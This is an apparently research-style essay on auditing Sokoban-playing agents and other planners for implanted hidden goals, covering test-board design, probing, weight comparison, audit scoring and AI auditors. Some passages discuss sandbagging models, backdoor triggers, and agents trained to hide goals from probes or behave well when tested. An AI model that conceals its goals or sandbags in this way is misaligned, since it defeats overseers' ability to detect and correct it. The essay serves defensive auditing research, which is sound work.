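An auditor who can only watch the agents play standard Boxoban levels will learn nothing about the hidden goal, because those levels have no tinted targets. If the levels include tinted targets, the auditor needs very few games. An ordinary agent fills the tinted target first about a quarter of the time, so the chance that it does so on at least eight of ten levels is about 1 in 2,400.

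Thinking of the tint is the hard part. An auditor who doesn't suspect it might check whether the agent prefers the nearest target, the highest one, or targets next to a wall. Testing 1,000 such wrong guesses at the same threshold would produce a false discovery only about a third of the time, and a few new levels would expose it. Good hypotheses are therefore harder to come by than data. Team 4 seems to have had the same problem, since Marks and colleagues thought it had too many hypotheses to search through without the training data.

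An auditor who can design boards is in a much better position. In the corridor below, m is a tinted target, and the rest of the ten-by-ten board is wall:

```
##########
#m$  @$. #
##########
```

The agent can finish in five moves if it pushes the right-hand box first, or in seven if it pushes the left-hand box first. Each empty square between the agent and the left-hand box adds one move to this difference. With no empty squares there, both orders take three moves, so only a preference can decide between them. The auditor should also test the agent on a mirror image of each board, because these networks often favour one direction.

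The auditor can also use the corridor to measure how much the agent will give up for the tinted target. Under FAR.AI's rewards and discount factor, with four empty squares, going left first is worth 9.82 points and going right first is worth 9.52. With five, which requires a bend in the corridor to fit on the board, the values are 9.12 and 9.17. An agent that maximized its reward would switch to going right first at five squares. The trained agent may well switch at a different length, but the switching point would give the auditor a rough idea of the size of the bonus.

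Other boards can separate explanations that agree on this one:

| What the agent has learned | Tint moves to the right-hand target | Tint on bare floor | Tinted target costs 15 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tinted target first if it is cheap | Goes right first | Ignores it | Fills the other target first |
| Fill the tinted target first at any cost | Goes right first | Ignores it | Fills the tinted target first |
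| Push boxes onto anything tinted | Goes right first | Pushes a box there | Probably fills the tinted target first |
| Start on the left | Goes left first | Goes left first | Depends on the side |

An auditor who has never seen the tint could look for it by recolouring one target and checking whether the order changes. Combining nine levels each of red, green and blue gives 729 colours, and a game in the corridor lasts only a few moves, so a computer could try them all quickly. Unfamiliar colours might also disrupt a clean agent's play, so the auditor would have to test the same colours on a clean agent for comparison.

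This resembles trigger inversion, which works backwards from a network to the input that sets off its hidden behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged AI models, calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. The method takes a lot of computation, but that matters little for a network as small as a Sokoban agent.

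### Looking inside the agent

With access to activations, the auditor could read the path channels, which represent where the boxes and the agent are going to move. In the corridor, the box channels should look much the same in a clean agent and one with the hidden goal, because both push the same boxes onto the same targets. The difference should be in the agent-movement channels. Before the first move, those of the agent with the hidden goal should lead towards the box on the same side as the tinted target.

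On an ordinary level, the tint could also change which box goes to which target, and then the box channels would differ too. An auditor who compared two boards differing only in the tint could see this before the agent touched anything. The channels might also show a route to the tinted target that the agent later gave up because it was too long, which watching the agent play would never reveal.

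Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't explain how the network orders its boxes, so an auditor can use their published mechanism to work out where to look for the effects of this goal, but not where to look for its cause.

The value head could reveal the hidden goal much more easily. Training with a bonus teaches the critic to predict it. In the corridor without empty squares, the bonus comes on the first move, and tinting a target should raise the value estimate by about two points. An auditor could read this number without understanding anything else about the network. Clean agents that received the bonus at random would probably show some rise too, but the makers would still do better to remove the value head before the audit, since removing it doesn't affect how the agent plays. If an agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, its critic would have no bonus to predict.

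### Comparing weights and inspecting levels

Reese and colleagues report that detection is much easier when agents are fine-tuned from a single source model, because an auditor can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. The obvious source model is the network that Taufeeque and colleagues released. Fine-tuning changes clean agents too, so the auditor would have to find a pattern in the changes.

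Agents trained from scratch are harder to compare because two networks can do the same thing with their channels in a different order, so subtracting one network's weights from the other's mostly produces noise. The US programme's linear method deals with this by sorting the weights before it classifies networks as clean or sabotaged. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applied such classifiers to the programme's datasets, whose tasks include reinforcement learning.

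This kind of classifier needs examples with known answers. DRC(3,3) has about 1.3 million weights, so with only ten labelled agents, a linear classifier could fit any labelling perfectly, even a wrong one. Training hundreds of agents for two billion steps each would be expensive. Even a successful classifier would show only that an agent resembles others with hidden goals, not what its goal is.

The input format also affects how easily an auditor could detect a tinted target. With coloured pixels, a tint uses the same three colour inputs as everything else, so an auditor couldn't detect it from the network's design. The symbolic input that Bush and colleagues used has a separate entry for each kind of square, so a tinted target would need its own entry, which an auditor would notice before running any levels.

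An auditor with access to the training levels would find a tint almost immediately. If 1% of 900,000 levels contained one, a short script that listed the colours in use would find 9,000 examples. The auditor would then know what to test, though not what the agent had learned about it. They could work out the rest from the reward records, which would show two unexplained points whenever the agent filled a tinted target first.

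Some goals would leave no trace in the levels. If the makers gave the agent extra reward for filling the highest target first, they could use ordinary Boxoban levels, and only the reward would be unusual. A good set of test agents should include goals of both kinds, because otherwise auditors would soon learn to start by looking for odd colours.

### Scoring the audit

The makers should write down each hidden goal before the audit, as a rule that anyone can apply to a board. If they decide afterwards what counts as a correct answer, they may accept a vague one such as "the goal involves colour", because it seems more accurate to someone who already knows about the tint.

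The pool should include clean agents, because without them an auditor could catch every hidden goal, and make no mistakes, by accusing every agent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five language models. Two were sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than they could, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors accused all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbagging models. When they could also train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly.

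For a planner, the decoys could be clean agents that pace unusually often or strongly favour one direction. Taylor and colleagues required auditors to give each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and each harmless one at most 50%, and to support every accusation with understandable evidence. Similar rules would work for Sokoban.

Suppose that five of ten agents have a hidden goal and that the auditor knows this number. There are 252 ways to choose five agents from ten, so an auditor who guesses has a 1 in 252 chance of sorting them all correctly. Finding four of the five is much less impressive, because there are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to choose four agents with a hidden goal and one without. A guesser therefore finds at least four in 26 cases out of 252, or about one time in ten. If ten auditors all guessed, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 4%. With only five agents,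 two of which have a hidden goal, a single guesser would sort them all correctly one time in ten.

Telling the auditor how many agents have a hidden goal also makes the task easier and hides whether the auditor tends to be cautious or suspicious, because every missed agent then produces exactly one false alarm. It would be better to toss a coin to decide whether each agent has a hidden goal. A guesser would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, and the pool might contain no agents with hidden goals.

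An auditor can also give probabilities instead of verdicts. The US programme first scored these with cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the auditor assigned to the truth. If an agent is clean, the penalty is 0.69 for giving a 50% probability of guilt, 2.3 for 90%, and infinite for 100%. Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, and the programme switched to the AUC. But the AUC depends only on how the auditor ranks the agents. An auditor who gave every guilty agent 99% and every clean one 98% would get a perfect AUC, yet would appear to accuse them all. A small Sokoban audit should therefore report false alarms separately.

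Even perfect sorting doesn't show that the auditor has found the goal. To test this, the auditor could state a rule and use it to predict which target the agent will fill first on 100 new boards. If the agent follows the tint on 90 of them, the rule "tinted target first" would predict those 90 correctly. Copying a clean agent's choices would get about a third right, because a clean agent picks the tinted target on a quarter of the 90 and might agree on the other ten. A partly correct rule would score in between, so the auditor would get partial credit without anyone having to judge the rule's wording.

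A claim about the agent's internals needs a different test. The auditor could propose an edit that should remove the hidden goal, and the makers could run it. Reese and colleagues describe a score for such repairs, which multiplies the share of bad behaviour removed by the share of normal performance kept. For Sokoban, the calculation should allow for the fact that even a clean agent fills the tinted target first 25% of the time. If an edit lowered this rate from 90% to 30% and the solve rate from 76% to 72%, the score would be

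(90 − 30)/(90 − 25) × 72/76 ≈ 0.87

An edit that simply broke the agent would score close to zero.

### Letting AI systems do the audit

Results with AI auditors are mixed. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 various tools for examining language models with implanted behaviours. With conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped with some models, but not with those trained most thoroughly to hide their behaviour.

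Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the investigator. It used them too little, couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A probe that predicts a planner's moves might fail to help an auditor for the same reasons, so it makes sense to test the auditor and its tools together.

AuditBench's scoring would be too generous for Sokoban. It allowed the investigator ten guesses and counted an audit as successful if any one was correct. That is reasonable when the behaviour could be almost anything, but if a planner's goal came from a list of 20, ten different random guesses would include the right one half the time.

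Station, the research environment in which Du and Chung gave AI agents Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network in October 2026, is the closest thing so far to an automated audit of a planner. Its agents' average of 75.8% of the original findings compares with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, which had at least as much experiment time, and 6.1% to 19.2% for AI Scientist-v2, depending on the model that ran it. By type of finding, the results were:

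| Findings | Number | Station (%) | Other systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What probes can read | 4 | 99.1 | 16.7–52.8 |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9 | 0–8.3 |
| What interventions do | 3 | 60.5 | 0 |

The other systems used some of the same underlying models, so how the agents worked together seems to matter a great deal. Station has a supervisor that stops agents from dropping a line of research too early, and it regularly makes them review whether their work is worthwhile. When Du and Chung removed both, the score fell to 57.9%, mostly because the agents did less with interventions. The other systems often started by choosing unsuitable things to probe for and never recovered.

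That is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate audits, but it is worrying that Station's agents missed that routes grow backwards from targets. This backward growth is one of the ways a destination enters the plan, so a wrong destination might be visible there. Automated auditors that can decode a plan but can't explain why it ends where it does could easily miss a hidden goal.

The task was also easier than an audit in two ways. Du and Chung asked whether the network forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour, which is a large hint about what to look for. They also scored only the 11 findings on their list, so additional false claims did not lower the score, and a system could do well on this test but still wrongly flag every clean agent in a pool. Their automated grading does seem reliable, since it agreed with one of the original paper's authors on 64 of 66 judgments.

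### Auditors who already know the mechanism

The planning paper came out in April 2025, and the models in Station have knowledge cutoffs between January 2025 and January 2026, so some of them may have been trained on it. Du and Chung point out that asking the models directly, without giving them the network, recovered few of the findings. The poor results of the other systems also suggest that memory alone wasn't enough. But even a vague memory that box directions are worth probing for could help an agent avoid a bad start.

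It is fair to use knowledge of the mechanism in an audit, since a real auditor would use everything published about the network. But this limits what a success would mean, because finding a goal in a DRC(3,3) after years of work on that design is much easier than in an unfamiliar network. Training with a new random seed would make the published channel numbers useless, but the same kinds of channel would probably still be there, so testing whether a method works without this knowledge would require a different architecture.

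A hidden goal that has been described publicly, such as filling a tinted target first, is a poor choice when the auditor is an AI system that may have read the description. The planner's makers could instead draw goals at random from a long private list. They should also ask the auditor, before it gets any access, to list the goals it considers most likely. If the list includes the right goal, the auditor may have guessed it from what researchers like to hide, and finding it in the network would be weaker evidence that the auditor can uncover hidden goals.

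## How far the findings carry to other networks

An audit method could work on a DRC(3,3) and fail on almost any other network, because the network's design and the game make this agent unusually easy to interpret. Its hidden state has the same shape as the board, each move changes only nearby squares, and every image the agent receives shows the goal. Researchers have also traced the planning mechanism in only one architecture playing one game. Other planning agents lack some of these advantages, so testing methods on them would give some indication of which ones work more widely.

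### What an audit takes from the board

Each channel of the DRC is a grid, so a researcher can lay it over the level and read the plan square by square. Bush and colleagues assumed that the agent represents facts about a square at the matching position in the grid, and that a linear probe can read them. They expect the first assumption to hold for some convolutional networks that play Atari games, but probably not for the fully connected networks that control simulated robots. In those networks, a probe would have to read a whole layer at once.

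A larger problem is knowing what to probe for. On a Sokoban board, the direction of the next push is a fairly obvious choice. For the Atari game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, Bush and colleagues suggest probing for the set of bricks the agent will remove with its next ten hits. An auditor who didn't think of the right concept would find nothing and might conclude that the agent had no plan.

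The mechanism also depends on the board. The plan extension kernels can encode the effect of a push because the kernels and the push both reach only one square. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this short reach also helps explain why the network has several channels for each direction. With copies in different layers, a route can grow by several squares in one time step. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention can pass information between any two positions in a single layer. A transformer would not have to extend a route square by square, so an auditor would probably not find plan extension kernels in it.

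Because the goal is visible, an auditor can easily test behaviour by moving or recolouring a target and watching what changes. The visible goal also means that the agent never has to remember it, so fixed filters can largely determine the agent's choice of destination. If an agent had to keep a goal in memory, the auditor would have to look for it in the activations and might have nothing on the screen to recolour.

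Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a searcher with none of these features. Their agent explores a branching tree that it can't see. At each node it learns only whether it has reached a dead end, the goal or neither, and it chooses its next move based on its past moves and observations. They prove that training a small, simplified transformer on trees one and then two levels deep, with a reward only for reaching the goal, produces depth-first search that also works on deeper trees. One attention head keeps track of the branches the agent has already tried. The other detects failures and makes the agent go back.

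This agent doesn't know where the goal is until it gets there, so it searches without a planned route to decode. When goals are more common in some branches and training discounts later rewards, the agent learns to try those branches first. An auditor might mistake this for a preference for the branches themselves, when it only reflects where goals usually were during training. The theorem concerns a very stylized network and provides little evidence about how actual language models search, but it shows that a method for finding planned routes can miss an effective search.

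### Other networks that play Sokoban

Within Sokoban, the plan representation doesn't depend on having three layers and three ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on DRC(1,1), which has one of each, and it reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted near pushes well and distant ones less well. Thinking time also improved this network's plan, but levels that needed more thinking steps didn't have longer solutions, unlike with DRC(3,3). The smaller network seems to plan in the same way over a shorter distance.

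Bush and colleagues tried two other network architectures, each trained for 100 million steps. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times per move, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. They used probes to find plans in both, and editing the plans changed the agents' routes. When given five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved another 5.3% of medium levels. DRC(1,9) solved only another 0.8%, although its decoded plan also became more accurate during those steps. Someone who tested only for a benefit from thinking time could easily have concluded that DRC(1,9) doesn't plan.

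DRC(9,1) is the more interesting of the two because it makes one pass per move, like an ordinary recurrent network. Its box plans are clearly readable only in layers 6 to 8, and its plans for the agent's path only in layers 8 and 9. The box probe was somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but editing box routes worked much better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network represents the box plan in several layers but can change it in only one.

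The same mismatch appears in a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. In Bush and colleagues' 24-block version, the box probe improved until about layer 10 and the agent probe until about layer 16, and each then got worse. But edits to both kinds of plan were very successful at the first layer, where the probes were less accurate. An auditor who tried to edit the goal at the layer where the probe scored best might wrongly conclude that the representation had no effect.

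Taufeeque and colleagues' smaller ResNet spreads its plan across layers. A probe that read all the layers reached an F1 score of 84.5%, while a probe on the best single layer reached 63.9%. The plan didn't improve from one move to the next, because the network has to compute it from scratch at every move. An audit that tracks how a plan develops over time would therefore have to track it through the layers, which seems a manageable change.

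However, all these networks use convolutions and preserve the board's spatial layout, so they test only some of the DRC's advantages. Nobody has traced a ResNet's planning through its weights in as much detail as DRC(3,3)'s, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other architectures may have learned a different algorithm.

### Changing the game

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. For 20 turns after eating a power pill, the agent can eat the ghosts too. The probe for the direction from which the agent will next enter a square worked well in Sokoban but found very little in Mini PacMan, even though the game is also played on a grid and the architecture is the same.

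After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded squares formed connected paths that often led to a pill or, when the ghosts were edible, to a ghost. These paths changed a great deal as the agent moved. The probes' scores were relatively low, and Bush and colleagues think the concepts they probed for only correlate with the ones the agent plans with. They don't report editing these paths, so it isn't clear that the agent uses them.

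Even the same architecture needed new labels on another grid, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reuse a Sokoban audit unchanged. Mini PacMan may be a better game for studying goals, though, because the agent's destination changes with the situation, whereas in Sokoban it is always a target. A researcher could look for the activations that change when a ghost becomes worth eating.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) moves further from puzzles. It studies agents in ForageWorld, an environment with predators and food sources that run out, where they see only part of their surroundings and must survive as long as they can. The study applies methods from animal research, including path analysis, statistical models of behaviour and decoding of the recurrent state, and finds structured, planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that have no built-in model of the world.

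That suggests learned foresight isn't limited to games where the agent can see the whole board. But a correct reading of a ForageWorld agent's plan is harder to define, because survival has no final position and a sensible plan may fail when a predator appears.

### A chess network that finds the winning move and plays another

The chess program Leela Chess Zero provides evidence from a much larger network. Its policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves, and was trained to predict how often the search tried each move. The program normally searches when it plays, but researchers have studied what the policy network can do alone, in a single pass.

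In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles in which the right move depends on what happens afterwards. They replaced the network's activations at one square with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. They also found attention heads that pass information from that square back to the square where the first move lands, and trained probes that could predict the second move.

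Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves. Probes predicted the seventh move poorly, though better than probes on a random network did, so it seems to be near the limit. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, which is fairly direct evidence that it considers more than one.

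In the chess network, however, the mechanism varies with the type of position. One attention head matters a great deal when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, as in a recapture, but less in other positions. For some types of puzzle, Cruz found no single head with a strong effect. The Sokoban network applies the same extension kernels everywhere, so an explanation of one route also explains much of the next. An auditor of the chess network couldn't assume that an explanation of one position would carry over to another in this way.

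A more serious difficulty is that the network may compute a good plan and not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela would output if its later layers contributed nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was different, compared with 23,601 the network solved. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

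The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles, where the later moves were decodable and influenced the output much as they did in solved puzzles, though with somewhat smaller effects. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safety-related concepts, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training target didn't favour this caution, since the search that the policy learned to imitate would have put almost all its weight on the winning move.

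The decoded plan points to the winning move, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles the network's value head rates the position after that move higher than the position after the move the network plays. These two independent readings would therefore mislead an auditor about what the network does, even though they agree. A Sokoban agent that had learned its hidden goal as a reflex could mislead an auditor in the same way. An auditor should check whether the decoded plan predicts the agent's moves, particularly on levels where the suspected goal and the official one call for different moves.

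Leela shows that learned look-ahead isn't limited to small convolutional networks or to pieces that move one square at a time. But Leela still represents each square separately, so the chess results don't show whether these methods would work on a network whose internal representation isn't organized by board square.

### A language model on a grid

Language models don't have a hidden state in the shape of a board, even when their task takes place on one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a maze written as text and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. They tried to recover the maze from the activations at a few positions in the text, just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished.

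In 11×11 mazes, a linear probe correctly identified the contents of only 39.1% of squares, while a nonlinear probe identified 75.7%. The nonlinear probe usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it recovered the walls poorly. It has at least three million weights, more than twice as many as the entire Sokoban agent. The probe wasn't given the maze as input, so the information must have come from the activations, but its success doesn't show that the model uses the information in that form.

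The plans were much shorter than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model's reasoning, and 41.5% using those from before. The earlier activations worked better for longer sequences, but the decoder still got the first five moves all correct only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that knew only the rough direction of the goal would also beat that.

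Editing the activations was harder still. When Arghal and colleagues replaced them with activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the model's moves changed only if the replacement covered all layers at once. Single-layer edits at the positions between the prompt and the answer, where the probes had read the map, had no effect. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, but the results differ sharply from those in Sokoban, where changing a few channels on one square usually redirects a box.

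Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on both the real map and the decoded one, which would be useful in any audit. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may come from a mistaken picture of the maze. However, this kind of analysis can lead auditors to excuse too many errors. Arghal and colleagues also allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, and each added position can only make the model's moves look more reasonable.

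In mazes with a key but no door, the language model also picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' agents collected too many keys because keys had been useful in their training levels. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the language model learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training text. If so, an auditor couldn't find the cause by examining the mazes.

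### Are puzzle agents any use for studying language models?

The best argument for studying puzzle agents is that researchers can check their interpretations against what the agent does. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for studying language models, but when Taufeeque and colleagues compared the Sokoban network's autoencoder features with the agent's actual moves, they found that the network's plain channels scored higher, by an average of 5.9 F1 points. Researchers often have no such record for a language model.

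The Sokoban result doesn't show that autoencoders fail on language models. The DRC's channels may be unusually clean, which would have left the autoencoders nothing to separate. Language models mix many concepts in the same activations, so autoencoders could be useful there. But the result does show that finding readable features isn't enough to show that a tool has helped.

Puzzle agents also allow more complete explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that even the most extensive accounts of language models describe what happens on a particular prompt, while an account based on weights applies to every input. Their own account is incomplete, but the small size of the network gives researchers some chance of filling the gaps. Retraining it also takes little compute, so they can test whether an explanation holds for another random seed or reward.

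Sokoban agents' lack of language is an advantage for testing some methods. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2024 that finding an objective inside a network could give more assurance than asking the network about it. A method that finds a Sokoban agent's goal can't be relying on what the agent says or on documents that describe the goal. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' auditing game found the answer through such documents. However, researchers can't use a puzzle agent to study written reasoning or how it can mislead, even though written reasoning is one of the most useful sources of evidence about a language model.

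Critics have a stronger case about deception. A Sokoban agent can't tell that it is being tested and has no reason to hide anything, so behavioural tests work far better on it than they would on a model that could recognize a test and behave well until it was over. If an audit of a Sokoban agent succeeded mainly because its boards were cleverly designed, that would be very little evidence that a similar audit would work on such a model.

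Researchers could imitate parts of this problem by training an agent to pursue its hidden goal only when a certain mark is absent from the board, then putting that mark on every board the auditor uses. They could also penalize the agent during training whenever a probe succeeds in reading its plan, and see whether other methods still find the plan. Neither design seems to have been tried on a Sokoban planner. They would test whether an auditor can find a goal that doesn't show in behaviour or that training has made hard to read. But because researchers would have trained the agent to conceal its goal, the experiments wouldn't show when or how a model would start to hide a goal by itself.

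The hardest objection to answer is that the goal is so simple. A tinted square is a specific thing in one place, whereas the goals that worry people, such as gaining influence or avoiding correction, are abstract, and a model might pursue them in thousands of very different ways. GPT-OSS-20B's map of a small maze was already much harder to read than the Sokoban agent's, even though a square in a maze is about as concrete as a goal can be. A method's success in finding a preference for one colour is therefore weak evidence that it would find anything more abstract.

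A method's failure on a Sokoban network can be more informative than its success, but only if the method is supposed to be general. If a technique for locating any network's objective can't find one in a network with 1.3 million parameters and a complete record of its moves, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. A technique that relies on conversation or on text in the training data could fail on Sokoban and still work very well on language models.

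### Questions a puzzle agent can still answer

Puzzle agents are best suited to questions about methods and training that don't involve language. One such question is how often an audit method reports a hidden goal in an agent that has none. Another is how much the random seed affects which of two equally rewarded goals an agent learns. A third is whether researchers can change a planner's destination without damaging its ability to find routes. Answering these questions requires many agents with known histories, which would be very expensive to produce at the scale of a modern language model.

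Researchers could test how much a method depends on the DRC by removing, one at a time, the features that make it easier to study. They could give the same hidden goal to a DRC, a ResNet and a transformer, and let the auditor practise only on the DRC. To remove the board-shaped state, they could use an LSTM without a grid, although the one that Guez and colleagues trained played considerably worse. To remove the visible goal, they could show the targets only on the first step of each level, so that the agent had to remember them.

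Each change would test a different part of an audit. A method that reads single channels would probably fail on the LSTM, but comparing two boards that differ only in one target's colour should still work. If the targets disappeared after the first step, the agent would have to keep the tinted target's position in its hidden state, and an auditor could try changing that stored position without changing the picture. If the agent then took a box to the new position by its own route, that would be good evidence that the auditor had found where the network stores its destination. The auditor would still have to show separately that the agent prefers tinted targets.
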